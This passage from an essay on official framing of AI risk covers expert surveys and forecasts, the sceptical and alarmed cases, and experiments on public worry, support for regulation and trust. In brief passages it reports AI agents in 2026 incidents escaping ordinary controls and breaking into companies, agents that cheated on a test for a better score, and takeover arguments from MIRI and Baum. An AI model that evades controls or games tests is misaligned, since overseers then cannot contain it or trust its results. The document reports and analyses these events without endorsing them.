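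"Unlikely" accurately describes the median estimate, but it leaves out the stakes. A patient is unlikely to die from an operation with a 5 percent risk of death, but that risk would be a reason to avoid most operations.

An accurate official statement would give the middle estimate, the spread on either side and the reasons for doubt. It could say, "In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' middle estimate of the chance that advanced AI leads to something as bad as human extinction was 5 percent; about four in ten put it lower, and about four in ten put it at 10 percent or more. Most of those invited didn't reply, and nobody knows how accurate such estimates are." A speaker with less time could say that most AI researchers think such an outcome is unlikely but don't consider the risk negligible.

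### Newer forecasts of what AI will be able to do

The 2023 figures are old, and AI researchers have no special training in prediction. Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of AI scientists, economists, and people from industry and policy. It also surveys the public and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, which suggests they took the questions seriously.

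*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's forecasts of capability. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. If AGI did arrive, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Here AGI means a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation and costs at most five times as much.

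AI nearly reached the level of one of the panel's forecasts while the survey was still open. The median expert expected AI to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. On 8 May, the organisation METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

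Different definitions explain little of this gap of more than twenty years. AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would be more capable than the panel's AGI, although the panel also set a limit on cost. The timing of the surveys explains more. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast mainly because of METR's November estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large acceleration by then below 4 percent.

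A surprise that big is a good reason to change a forecast, but the new forecast relies heavily on a single assessment that outsiders can't fully check. The group's own methods also gave different dates, from February 2027 to mid-2028.

### Newer estimates of catastrophe

Forecasts that AI will soon do all white-collar work don't cover deaths, which the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about separately in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). It defined a catastrophe as more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period dying by the end of it. Experts gave one estimate for a world in which AI was still only a capable assistant by 2030, and another for one in which it could match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work.

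The table also includes two sets of figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026): the experts' estimates with no assumption about speed, and four AI models' estimates, produced on 10 September, for a catastrophe of about the same size.

| AI-caused catastrophe | Experts, slow progress | Experts, no assumption | Experts, rapid progress | AI models, no assumption |
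|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.47% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 12.3% |

The median expert's estimate for 2050 or 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, so some of the disagreement about catastrophe is about how fast AI will advance. But a panellist with the median estimates who became convinced that Lifland and colleagues were right about 2027, and so switched to the rapid-progress estimate, would still be at 10 percent by 2100. That is far below Yampolskiy's 99 percent, and below the 25 percent chance of human extinction that the Forecasting Research Institute attributes to Amodei.

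These numbers are not directly comparable with those of 2023 because the questions differ. A war that killed a billion people would meet the panel's definition but would not count as extinction. If machines permanently took all important decisions without killing anyone, that could count as severe disempowerment in the 2023 survey but would not meet the panel's definition. The panel also answered before the incidents of July 2026. The AI models answered after them and gave higher figures than the human experts, though the models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute takes these estimates seriously because an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test in July. That test cannot include extinctions, so it is weak evidence of skill at predicting them.

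Experts come much closer to agreement on smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters, who are often sceptical about extinction, gave 70 percent, and the public gave 35 percent. An official who told people to expect a deadly or very expensive AI accident within 25 years would be closer to expert opinion than one who talked about extinction, and would probably surprise more of the audience.

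The panel also estimated the risk of democracies becoming authoritarian, which official texts seldom mention. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert estimated about a 25 percent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. That is five times the same experts' estimate for a mass-death catastrophe by 2050.

### What the experts disagree about

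Some of the disagreement over dates comes from how the questions are worded. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year by which machines would have a 50 percent chance of doing every task better than people, and the typical answer was 17 years away. They asked the other half how likely this was by given years, and those answers put the 50 percent point 34 years away. Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" moved the date for a 50 percent chance from 2047 to 2116.

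Experts also disagree about whether AI will pursue goals that nobody intended. In 2023, 82 percent of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some leading systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Yet "take actions to attain power" was the only one of eleven traits whose median was below even odds. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found an ingenious way to cheat on a test, but they did it for a better score rather than for power, so people on both sides can cite the attack as support.

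The Forecasting Research Institute reports that optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about how institutions would respond to the first serious accidents. Some expected those accidents to lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity could die. Experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count toward the forecast because the models had already been released, but it showed that a government could act quickly.

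Experts may also disagree because many of them haven't studied the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that many people highly skilled in machine learning had limited exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. But more than half of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Unfamiliarity with the subject can't fully explain the disagreement, because respondents who had barely considered it gave the same median estimate as everyone else.

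Estimates of the risk also depend on who counts as an expert. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports a discussion among 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The concerned group gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12 percent. Everyone in the concerned group was a specialist in the field, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. A government could therefore get the number it wanted by choosing whether to consult skilled forecasters or people who have studied the danger, and in either case say that it had asked the experts.

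### The sceptical case

The best-known recent statement of the sceptical case is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because organisations and laws adapt slowly even when invention is fast. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may become very capable but deny that this would quickly give it power. They think people can keep control by fairly ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access. They want governments to make society more resilient to many kinds of accident, and are wary of restricting AI to prevent speculative risks.

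The incidents of July 2026 fit this view better than one might expect, because the agents got out through lapses in these ordinary controls. Automated AI research fits it less well. Hospitals, banks and ministries may slow AI's effects by taking years to adopt it, but that hardly slows a laboratory that uses its own models to build the next ones. A sceptic can still doubt how much AI research is automated, as Salvaggio did in November when he criticised METR's estimate.

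Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, treated the risk as the probability that AI systems have the abilities to take over the world, multiplied by the probability that their goals would then lead to catastrophe. He listed six relevant abilities, including hacking, manipulating people and improving their own intelligence. Models in 2024 seemed to him well short of these abilities, and he concluded that more aggressive regulation might be unwarranted unless warning signs appeared.

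The events of 2026 fell far short of a takeover, but they included early forms of hacking, manipulation and self-improvement. Anyone who accepted Baum's reasoning in 2024 should therefore now want governments to do more than he advised.

### The alarmed case

Oldenburg and Papyshev chose the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established research group, to represent people who fear extinction. MIRI argues that AI smarter than humans will pursue its own objectives, seek control and resources to achieve them, and kill people either because they are in the way or as a side effect. "ASI [artificial superintelligence] will be able to destroy us," it writes. It wants governments to jointly halt or strictly limit development and to have an "off switch" ready.

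Lifland and colleagues described a more immediate risk in November 2026. They wrote that companies were "not on track to align" an AI that could replace the companies' own researchers. If a company used a misaligned AI to design later ones, the flaw could pass into every system that followed. They added that China would probably be able to steal the recipe for training such an AI. They want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Legislators had already heard their argument, since the AI Futures Project lists testimony that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group, gave to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

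MIRI's argument is harder to defend because it depends on a prediction of what superintelligent AI *will* do. Lifland and colleagues can make their case for a pause with a weaker claim, that nobody will be able to show such a system is safe before a company relies on it. A sceptic who puts the chance of disaster at only 5 percent could accept that claim and still think a pause would sacrifice too much.

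### How official texts report the dispute

The *International AI Safety Report* presents expert disagreement about loss of control as a finding. The interim version of May 2024 reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and some saw it as a low-likelihood risk that deserved attention because of its severity. The January 2025 edition kept the same three groups but changed "low" to "modest". The 2026 edition again described wide disagreement and gave reasons on both sides.

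The 2025 edition and its first update were more definite about the present. The House of Lords Library drew on both when it told peers, before their January 2026 debate, that experts "agree" AI systems were not currently capable of undermining human control. This was one of the few points of consensus, and it needed qualifying within eight months, after the UN panel published its brief on loss of control.

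Ministers tend to describe expert opinion more briefly. In a written answer in December 2025, quoted by the House of Lords Library, Narayan said that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention". British officials had used the phrase "many experts" in 2023 to make the opposite point, writing that many experts thought an existential threat highly unlikely.

Both statements are true, because "many" can describe any large group. Of the 2,704 researchers who answered the 2023 question about extremely bad outcomes, roughly 1,020 put the chance at 10 percent or more and roughly 1,680 put it lower. The public can learn from the phrase "many experts" that some qualified people hold a view, which is useful when the danger sounds like science fiction, but not whether those people are a majority or a fringe.

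Rough acknowledges "ongoing disagreements" in her Commons briefing without describing how opinion divides. Other texts mention no dispute. The Bletchley signatories could hardly have mentioned one, since their declaration would then have said that some of them might be wrong. A head of government who speaks alone has no such reason to leave it out, and Sunak added in 2023 that some experts thought the worst case would never happen.

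### False consensus and false balance

False consensus means presenting a disputed claim as something experts agree on. False balance is the opposite fault of giving competing views equal weight when one has far more evidence or supporters.

The best example of false consensus is von der Leyen's suggestion in September 2026 that "the people developing the technology" were clear about the need to slow down. The company heads she meant are only a few of those people, and researchers as a whole have shown no such agreement. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 what speed of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 percent chose slower, 27 percent the current speed and 38 percent faster. Opinion may well have shifted since, but she cited no evidence that it had. She could have cited the same survey's finding that 70 percent of respondents wanted society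 to give AI safety research more priority.

The best example of false balance comes from the most careful of the official texts, the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. It says that "some" experts think loss of control implausible, "some" think it likely, and "some" are in between, and a reader will naturally imagine three groups of similar size. In the 2023 survey, only a tenth of respondents gave at least a 25 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, so those who thought one likely were a small minority. The comparison isn't exact, because someone could expect people to lose control of AI and still expect humanity to survive. But the writers knew the survey literature and could have added rough proportions. Without them, the sentence makes both extremes look more popular than they probably are.

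### Did the wording follow opinion, incidents or elections?

In 2023 official warnings became much stronger while researchers' opinions barely moved. Grace and colleagues closed their survey on 24 October, two days before Sunak's speech. Respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction was the same as in 2022, and the share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance had fallen from 48 to 38 percent. The concern had become more visible because millions of people had tried ChatGPT and famous scientists had signed the extinction statement. Sunak and von der Leyen were responding to a few prominent experts whose views were already public.

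A change of government clearly explains the American shift in early 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, nine days before the first full edition of the scientific report appeared. The British case is less clear, since Labour had been in power for seven months when Kyle renamed the safety institute. Changes in expert forecasts don't explain it either. Kokotajlo and two colleagues pushed back their forecast dates for AGI during 2025, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), but Kyle renamed the institute in February, before most of that year's evidence had come in.

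The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, but no leader is known to have changed a speech because of it. British and European official wording did not change until September 2026, after AI agents had broken into real companies. A change of minister can't explain the British shift, because Narayan wrote both the answer about "many experts" and the September statement on the incidents.

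By contrast, expert judgment seems to have prompted the British shift in wording between September and the end of November, perhaps because it came from the government's own staff in a letter addressed to the prime minister. Burnham was prime minister throughout, and the main new evidence, which METR and then the AI Security Institute had assessed, was about AI speeding up its own development.

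## What framing does to policy support and trust

Someone who heard Burnham warn of a tipping point in November 2026 could have reacted in four ways that are easy to confuse. She might have worried more about AI, wanted a new law, thought better or worse of Burnham for speaking so plainly, or gained or lost trust in the British state to manage AI. Any mixture is possible, so she could have come away frightened, keen on a law, impressed by Burnham and certain that the government would mismanage AI.

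Support for AI regulation does seem to be largely separate from trust in government. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to think it needed regulation, but trust in government or technology firms made no clear difference. Officials who frighten people about AI may therefore increase support for a law without increasing trust in government.

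Much of the experimental evidence on AI is about how worried people are. Less of it is about their support for policies, and very little is about their trust in officials who talk about AI.

### The distraction argument

Critics of the Bletchley summit said that talk of extinction distracts from existing harms. The editors of *Nature* took the same view, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday" in an editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. The House of Lords committee that called fears of extinction exaggerated also said that these fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

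The argument needs three premises:

1. Warnings about extinction make people more concerned about extinction.
2. People who become more concerned about extinction become less concerned about present harms, such as bias and misinformation.
3. When the public is less concerned about a harm, governments do less about it.
4. So warnings about extinction lead governments to do less about present harms.

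Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first two premises in three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its present harms and a third about its benefits. Each participant in these groups read five headlines with a few lines of text under each, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone as similar as possible across topics.

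The results supported the first premise. On a scale from 1 to 5, the extinction headlines raised people's average rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one point and the rest not moving.

The experiments gave little support to the second premise, that extinction warnings distract people from present harms. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms, by 0.18 points. The only result in the critics' favor came from the second experiment, where readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses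 they were testing, and it didn't recur in the third and largest experiment.

One weakness of ratings is that participants can give every harm eight out of ten, while a minister with time for only one bill has to choose which harms to address. A study that asked people to divide a fixed budget between preventing extinction and preventing bias might find a distraction effect.

The experiments also did not test the third premise, or a version of the argument that doesn't depend on public opinion, which is that officials who spend a summit on frontier models have less time for biased software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) counts the result of Hoes and Gilardi against distraction in individual minds, but leaves open what happens to official agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Researchers would have to track money and staff time to find out. The British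 institute's blog is a small piece of evidence against this institutional version, since its posts on social effects continued while its posts on loss of control multiplied.

In another version of the distraction argument, talk of extinction fuels hype and investment, which supposedly draw attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment and the investment caused the fears. That order seems more likely, although a famous warning that AI might end the world probably helped AI companies' reputation for technical brilliance.

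### Experiments on support for rules

Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about their support for AI policies, but their article reports results on perceived risk, not policy support. The evidence on policy support comes from other studies and is mixed.

An experiment in May 2024 tested how reading about AI's dangers or benefits affected about 3,000 Americans' support for regulating it. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's dangers, some read one of similar length on its benefits, and the rest read only a short definition of AI. They all then rated, from 1 to 7, how important it was for the federal government to regulate AI's further development. The article on dangers raised the average rating by 0.21 points. The article on benefits increased support for developing AI but did not reduce support for regulating it.

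The article on dangers covered jobs, surveillance, robots and education, so its effects offer little evidence of how readers would respond to warnings about extinction. It also made readers 0.22 points less confident that science can overcome problems, a drop about as large as the gain in support for regulation.

For an Oxford master's dissertation that tested messages about extinction, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles on catastrophic AI risk. One article was frightening, one focused on promising efforts to reduce the risk, and the third moved from fear to hope. In the control group, 2 percent of people rated the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 9 percent of those who read the frightening article. If the four groups were the same size, that is roughly 6 people in the control group and 27 in the other.

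All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest on average after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were too small to rule out chance. Johanna found that readers' belief that regulation would work helped explain the hopeful article's effect. Fear did more to increase support for a six-month pause in some AI development. She advises caution about her results because this was her first study of this kind and she tested too many things. There was also only one article for each emotion, so other features of the articles might explain the differences.

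If the result on regulation holds up, setting out four principles alongside his warning was a sensible way for Burnham to win support, though the warning alone would have frightened people more.

Other experiments used narrower subjects:

- Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, told some of 2,142 Americans that AI would help the environment. These people became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies.
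- Heinrich and Witko found that a message about AI taking jobs raised support for regulation among people who knew more about technology, according to *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025).
- In March 2024 Menon and Zhang told Americans that AI able to replace workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that the people given the nearest date were not significantly more alarmed than those given the distant ones.

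The opportunity frame reduced support for regulation in one experiment and had no effect on it in another. A specific benefit may persuade people better than a list of benefits, but two studies can't settle that. Menon and Zhang's result gives reason to doubt that urgency persuades people, as Burnham may have expected it to when he said that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer". But their study was about jobs, and people may react differently to a deadline for losing control of AI.

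The most quoted evidence against talking about extinction is a message test. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans four short messages at a time, from a set of 18, and asked which would be most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Of the six themes tested, jobs came first, children also did very well, and existential risk came last. Weapons of mass destruction did better than existential risk, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which gives some support to officials who prefer to talk about security.

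A test like this ranks messages against one another but can't show whether any of them changes people's minds, because the winner might only repeat what people already believed and even the lowest-ranked message might persuade them. People may also be poor judges of what would make them sign a petition. The ranking is useful to Trippenbach and colleagues, who work in advocacy and wanted to know how to mobilise the public. But a minister who wants to inform people accurately has no reason to leave out a danger because it polls badly.

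### The competition frame

Few good experiments have tested the frame that Trump uses most, the race with China. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports an older American experiment on messages about an arms race, and concludes that communicating the dangers of such a race requires explaining the policy trade-offs. Recent polls offer some clues.

Gallup found that 39 percent of Americans favoured developing autonomous weapons that use AI, but 53 percent did when asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first. That 14-point difference is large by the standards of this research. But the second question changes the facts as well as the emphasis, so someone who opposes building such weapons first but supports matching another country's isn't being manipulated.

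Describing AI as a race with China seems less effective at turning the public against regulation. In April 2026, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* found that a majority of American voters, when forced to choose, preferred stricter rules even if that might mean giving up the lead to China. Trump's argument against slowing down had been public for more than a year by then.

Americans may not share his starting point either. He says that the country is ahead "by a lot", but in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults by Pew Research Center (2026), respondents were three times as likely to say China was more advanced as to say the United States was, and many weren't sure. In the same survey, 43 percent considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* sounds much more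 enthusiastic, but RAND asked for a score from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"), and mentioning the national interest probably raises scores.

### What admitting uncertainty does to trust

Officials often seem to avoid numbers because they think the public would lose confidence in a government that admits doubt. Researchers have tested that belief fairly well, though on subjects other than AI.

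van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read the estimate with a sentence saying that it was somewhat uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. Other participants read similar texts about tigers in India or global temperatures.

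The range slightly reduced trust in the number, and the verbal caveat reduced it much more. If ratings followed a bell curve, about 77% of people who saw a bare figure would have trusted it more than the average person who read the verbal caveat did. For the range, the equivalent is about 57%, where 50% would mean no difference. The verbal caveat also slightly reduced trust in the people who wrote the report, while the range did not.

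Across all four experiments, giving a range slightly reduced trust in the number but made no detectable difference to trust in the source. The pattern also held for immigration figures, and people hostile to immigration reacted to the uncertainty much as everyone else did. On 15 October 2019 the researchers also tested ranges on the BBC's website, where 1,531 readers answered questions after seeing one of three versions of a live news story. Some read that unemployment was 3.9 percent, and others that it was between 3.7 and 4.1 percent. Those who saw the range considered the figure less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians behind it about as much as those who saw the single number.

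Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. Giving a range again lowered trust in the number only slightly, if at all, and had no effect on trust in the source.

Older research with a government as the speaker has more mixed results. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews studies in which officials gave a range for an environmental health risk. Between 25 and 49 percent of participants took the range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 percent took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

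These findings may not fully carry over to warnings about AI. Van der Bles and colleagues studied only uncertainty about present facts that statisticians have measured, such as unemployment, and they distinguish this from uncertainty about forecasts. The chance of an AI catastrophe is a forecast. They also found that doubling the width of the range did no clear further harm, but an honest range for AI would be much wider than that. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the sceptical and concerned groups' estimates were more than a hundredfold apart. A reader who sees "somewhere between 0.1 and 20 percent" may well decide that the officials have no idea.

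The experiments don't show that a numerical range that wide is harmless, but they undermine the assumption that expressing uncertainty in words is safer. The directors of the AI Security Institute told Burnham that the extent of AI's self-improvement was "highly uncertain", which is closer to the verbal caveat that reduced trust than to the numerical range that mostly didn't.

### The cost of reassurance

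Britain's handling of BSE, or mad cow disease, is a famous example of the opposite policy, playing a risk down. For years ministers told the public that beef from affected herds was safe to eat. On 20 March 1996 they announced that the disease had probably passed to humans. An inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips published its findings in October 2000.

The Phillips inquiry found that the government did not lie about BSE. It believed the risk to people was remote and was preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says*, the government also wanted to protect beef exports. According to The Irish Times' *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers*, officials kept repeating that beef was safe without explaining that BSE might spread to humans. Hansard (2000), the official record of Parliament,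 quotes the inquiry's conclusion that after the 1996 announcement "the public felt that they had been betrayed", and that confidence in what the government said about risk had also suffered.

The ministers believed what they said, and most of the evidence they had at first may have supported them, but their sincerity did not protect them. Their mistake was to leave out a possibility they considered unlikely. According to a Health Foundation summary, the inquiry advised governments to be open about risks and take reasonable precautions even when harm to people seems improbable.

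By that standard Sunak did rather well in 2023. He told people not to lose sleep over losing control of AI, but he had first told them the worst case. Narayan's statement of September 2026 is riskier. He said that good practice would "almost certainly" have prevented the summer's incidents. If agents cause serious damage at an organisation that did follow good practice, people will remember that claim, and few will remember that he was talking only about the summer's incidents.

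BSE is a single case, however, and Phillips judged it after everyone knew how it had turned out. Reassurances that prove correct don't lead to inquiries. The case also doesn't show how much trust a government would lose by warning of a disaster that never comes. If officials correctly announced a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, there would still be a 95 percent chance that none occurred, and many people would then conclude that the officials had been scaremongering. Some of the public would forgive them if they had stated the number clearly, but nobody knows how many.

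### Current polls and their wording

American polls show more worry than enthusiasm. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters whether they were more excited about AI's growth or more concerned about its risks, and 56 percent were more concerned while 18 percent were more excited. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that 60 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity. The best figures to hand on trust in government come from Developments Today's *A widening global split over artificial intelligence*, which took them from a summary of research at Stanford.

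| Outcome | Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry | AI Policy Institute, US, June 2026 | More excited about AI's growth, or more concerned about its risks? | 56% concerned, 18% excited |
| Worry | Trippenbach and colleagues, US, UK, France, Germany and Poland, June 2025 | Concern about AI's effect on jobs, and on relationships | 57% and 60% concerned |
| Trust in government | Developments Today, several countries | Trust in one's own government to regulate AI responsibly | Singapore 81%, Indonesia 76%, Malaysia 73%, US 31% |
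| Support for rules | Lundgren and Tallberg, seven countries, December 2025 | "To what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" | Average agreement in all seven; highest in China, the UK and the US |
| Support for rules | Cobb County Courier, US | Should government strictly regulate AI? | 58% agree |

The United States had the lowest trust in its government to regulate AI of any country in the Stanford data, yet Americans were among the strongest supporters of regulation in the survey by Lundgren and Tallberg. People can want AI regulated without much trust in the government that would do it. The combination may also mean that Americans would quickly turn against a badly run regulator.

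Lundgren and Tallberg also had people choose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, roughly 56% of the time against 44%. Support for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. In China the difference was small enough to be due to chance. People in most of the countries preferred international rules to national ones, but Americans had no clear preference and the Chinese preferred national rules. This may limit the public pressure on either government to reach an agreement.

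Wording can make a large difference to support. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns on AI and also runs polls, found that voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78 to 8 percent. But the question used a catastrophe frame. It said the standards would stop AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, while the other option left all responsibility with users. When the institute asked about testing the most capable models for national security, 59 percent supported oversight.

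The institute's best example of a wording effect is a question about banning a local data centre. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent chose the ban. When the alternative was a data centre with safeguards, only 38 percent chose the identically worded ban. The 19-point drop is reasonable, since the second alternative was better, but a campaigner could accurately publish either figure as "support for a ban".

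High support for AI safety policies is also weak evidence that people consider AI a priority. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Someone can support every AI safety proposal in a poll and still vote based on other issues, such as food prices.

### Why a poll after a speech proves little

If a British poll had found 60 percent of people worried about AI in early November 2026 and 65 percent in early December, a newspaper would probably attribute the rise to Burnham's warning. That explanation might be wrong for several reasons.

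The difference could be chance. The AI Policy Institute gives a margin of error of 4.2 points for its poll of about 1,000 people, and the margin on the difference between two polls of that size is about 6 points. The difference could also reflect other events, since the AI Security Institute published its Zero Energy results the day after Burnham spoke and there had been a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Worry may already have been rising for months. It may also have prompted the speech, because politicians read polls and tend to give speeches about what voters have started to worry about.

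Surveying the same people before and after solves only part of this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who had chosen to attend a talk at Harvard about extinction risk from AI. Such people aren't typical, and some may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. The paper also shows how much results depend on who is surveyed. In July 2023, 70 percent of American voters in one poll agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, while about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed with it the following year.

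The same caution applies to polls that show no change. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that the share of people worried about losing control of AI has stayed at about 60 percent despite years of prominent warnings, and they take this as a sign that the warnings failed. But without the warnings, worry might have fallen as people got used to chatbots that help with homework.

### The experiment that is missing

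Random assignment solves these problems, since chance alone decides who reads which text. But participants in the existing experiments read one text once and answer questions a few minutes later. The effects may fade within days, and hardly anyone has checked whether they do. Outside an experiment, the same person might hear Burnham, a technology executive and Trump in one day, and each might cancel some of the others' influence.

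The biggest gap in the evidence is how the speaker affects people's responses. A minister differs from an anonymous headline because people already have opinions about ministers, as they do about scientists. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* found that Americans saw AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, largely because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences. One recent experiment does include governments. In data for *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, Zhang (2026) describes an April 2026 experiment in which 635 Chinese adults read about AI risks from one of six sources, including governments, scientists and AI companies. It measured fear, the credibility of the information, and trust in AI and in science. However, each of the 12 combinations of source and risk had only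 about 53 people, and a result from China might not hold in a country where newspapers routinely criticize the government.

A better experiment would use officials' actual words. One group would read Burnham's warning about losing control, another a security warning about hackers, and a third a speech about AI's benefits, while a control group would read about an unrelated topic. Within each group, half would be told that the words came from the government and half that they came from independent scientists who had said much the same. Some warnings would express no uncertainty, some would include a phrase such as "highly uncertain", and some would give a numerical range.

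Afterwards the researchers would ask separately about worry, support for a named law, trust in the speaker, and trust in the government to manage AI, and ask again after a week and after three months. Half the participants would also read a reply from someone who disagreed.

The study would need about 4,100 people in each group, or some 16,500 for the four main texts, to have a good chance of detecting a rise in support for a law from 60 to 63 percent. If a third of them dropped out before the last round, it would have to start with about 25,000. Testing whether a message works better from one speaker than another would take even more people. A study this size would be expensive for a university, but a government about to ask the public to accept a new law could easily afford it.

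The researchers could also use the later rounds to test whether Phillips's finding about BSE applies to AI. Before the three-month questions, they could give half the participants a true report of a new AI incident. If people who had earlier read a reassuring statement then lost more trust in the government than people who had read a warning, that would be the first direct evidence that the finding applies. Responses from the other half would show how much a warning reduces trust when no incident follows.
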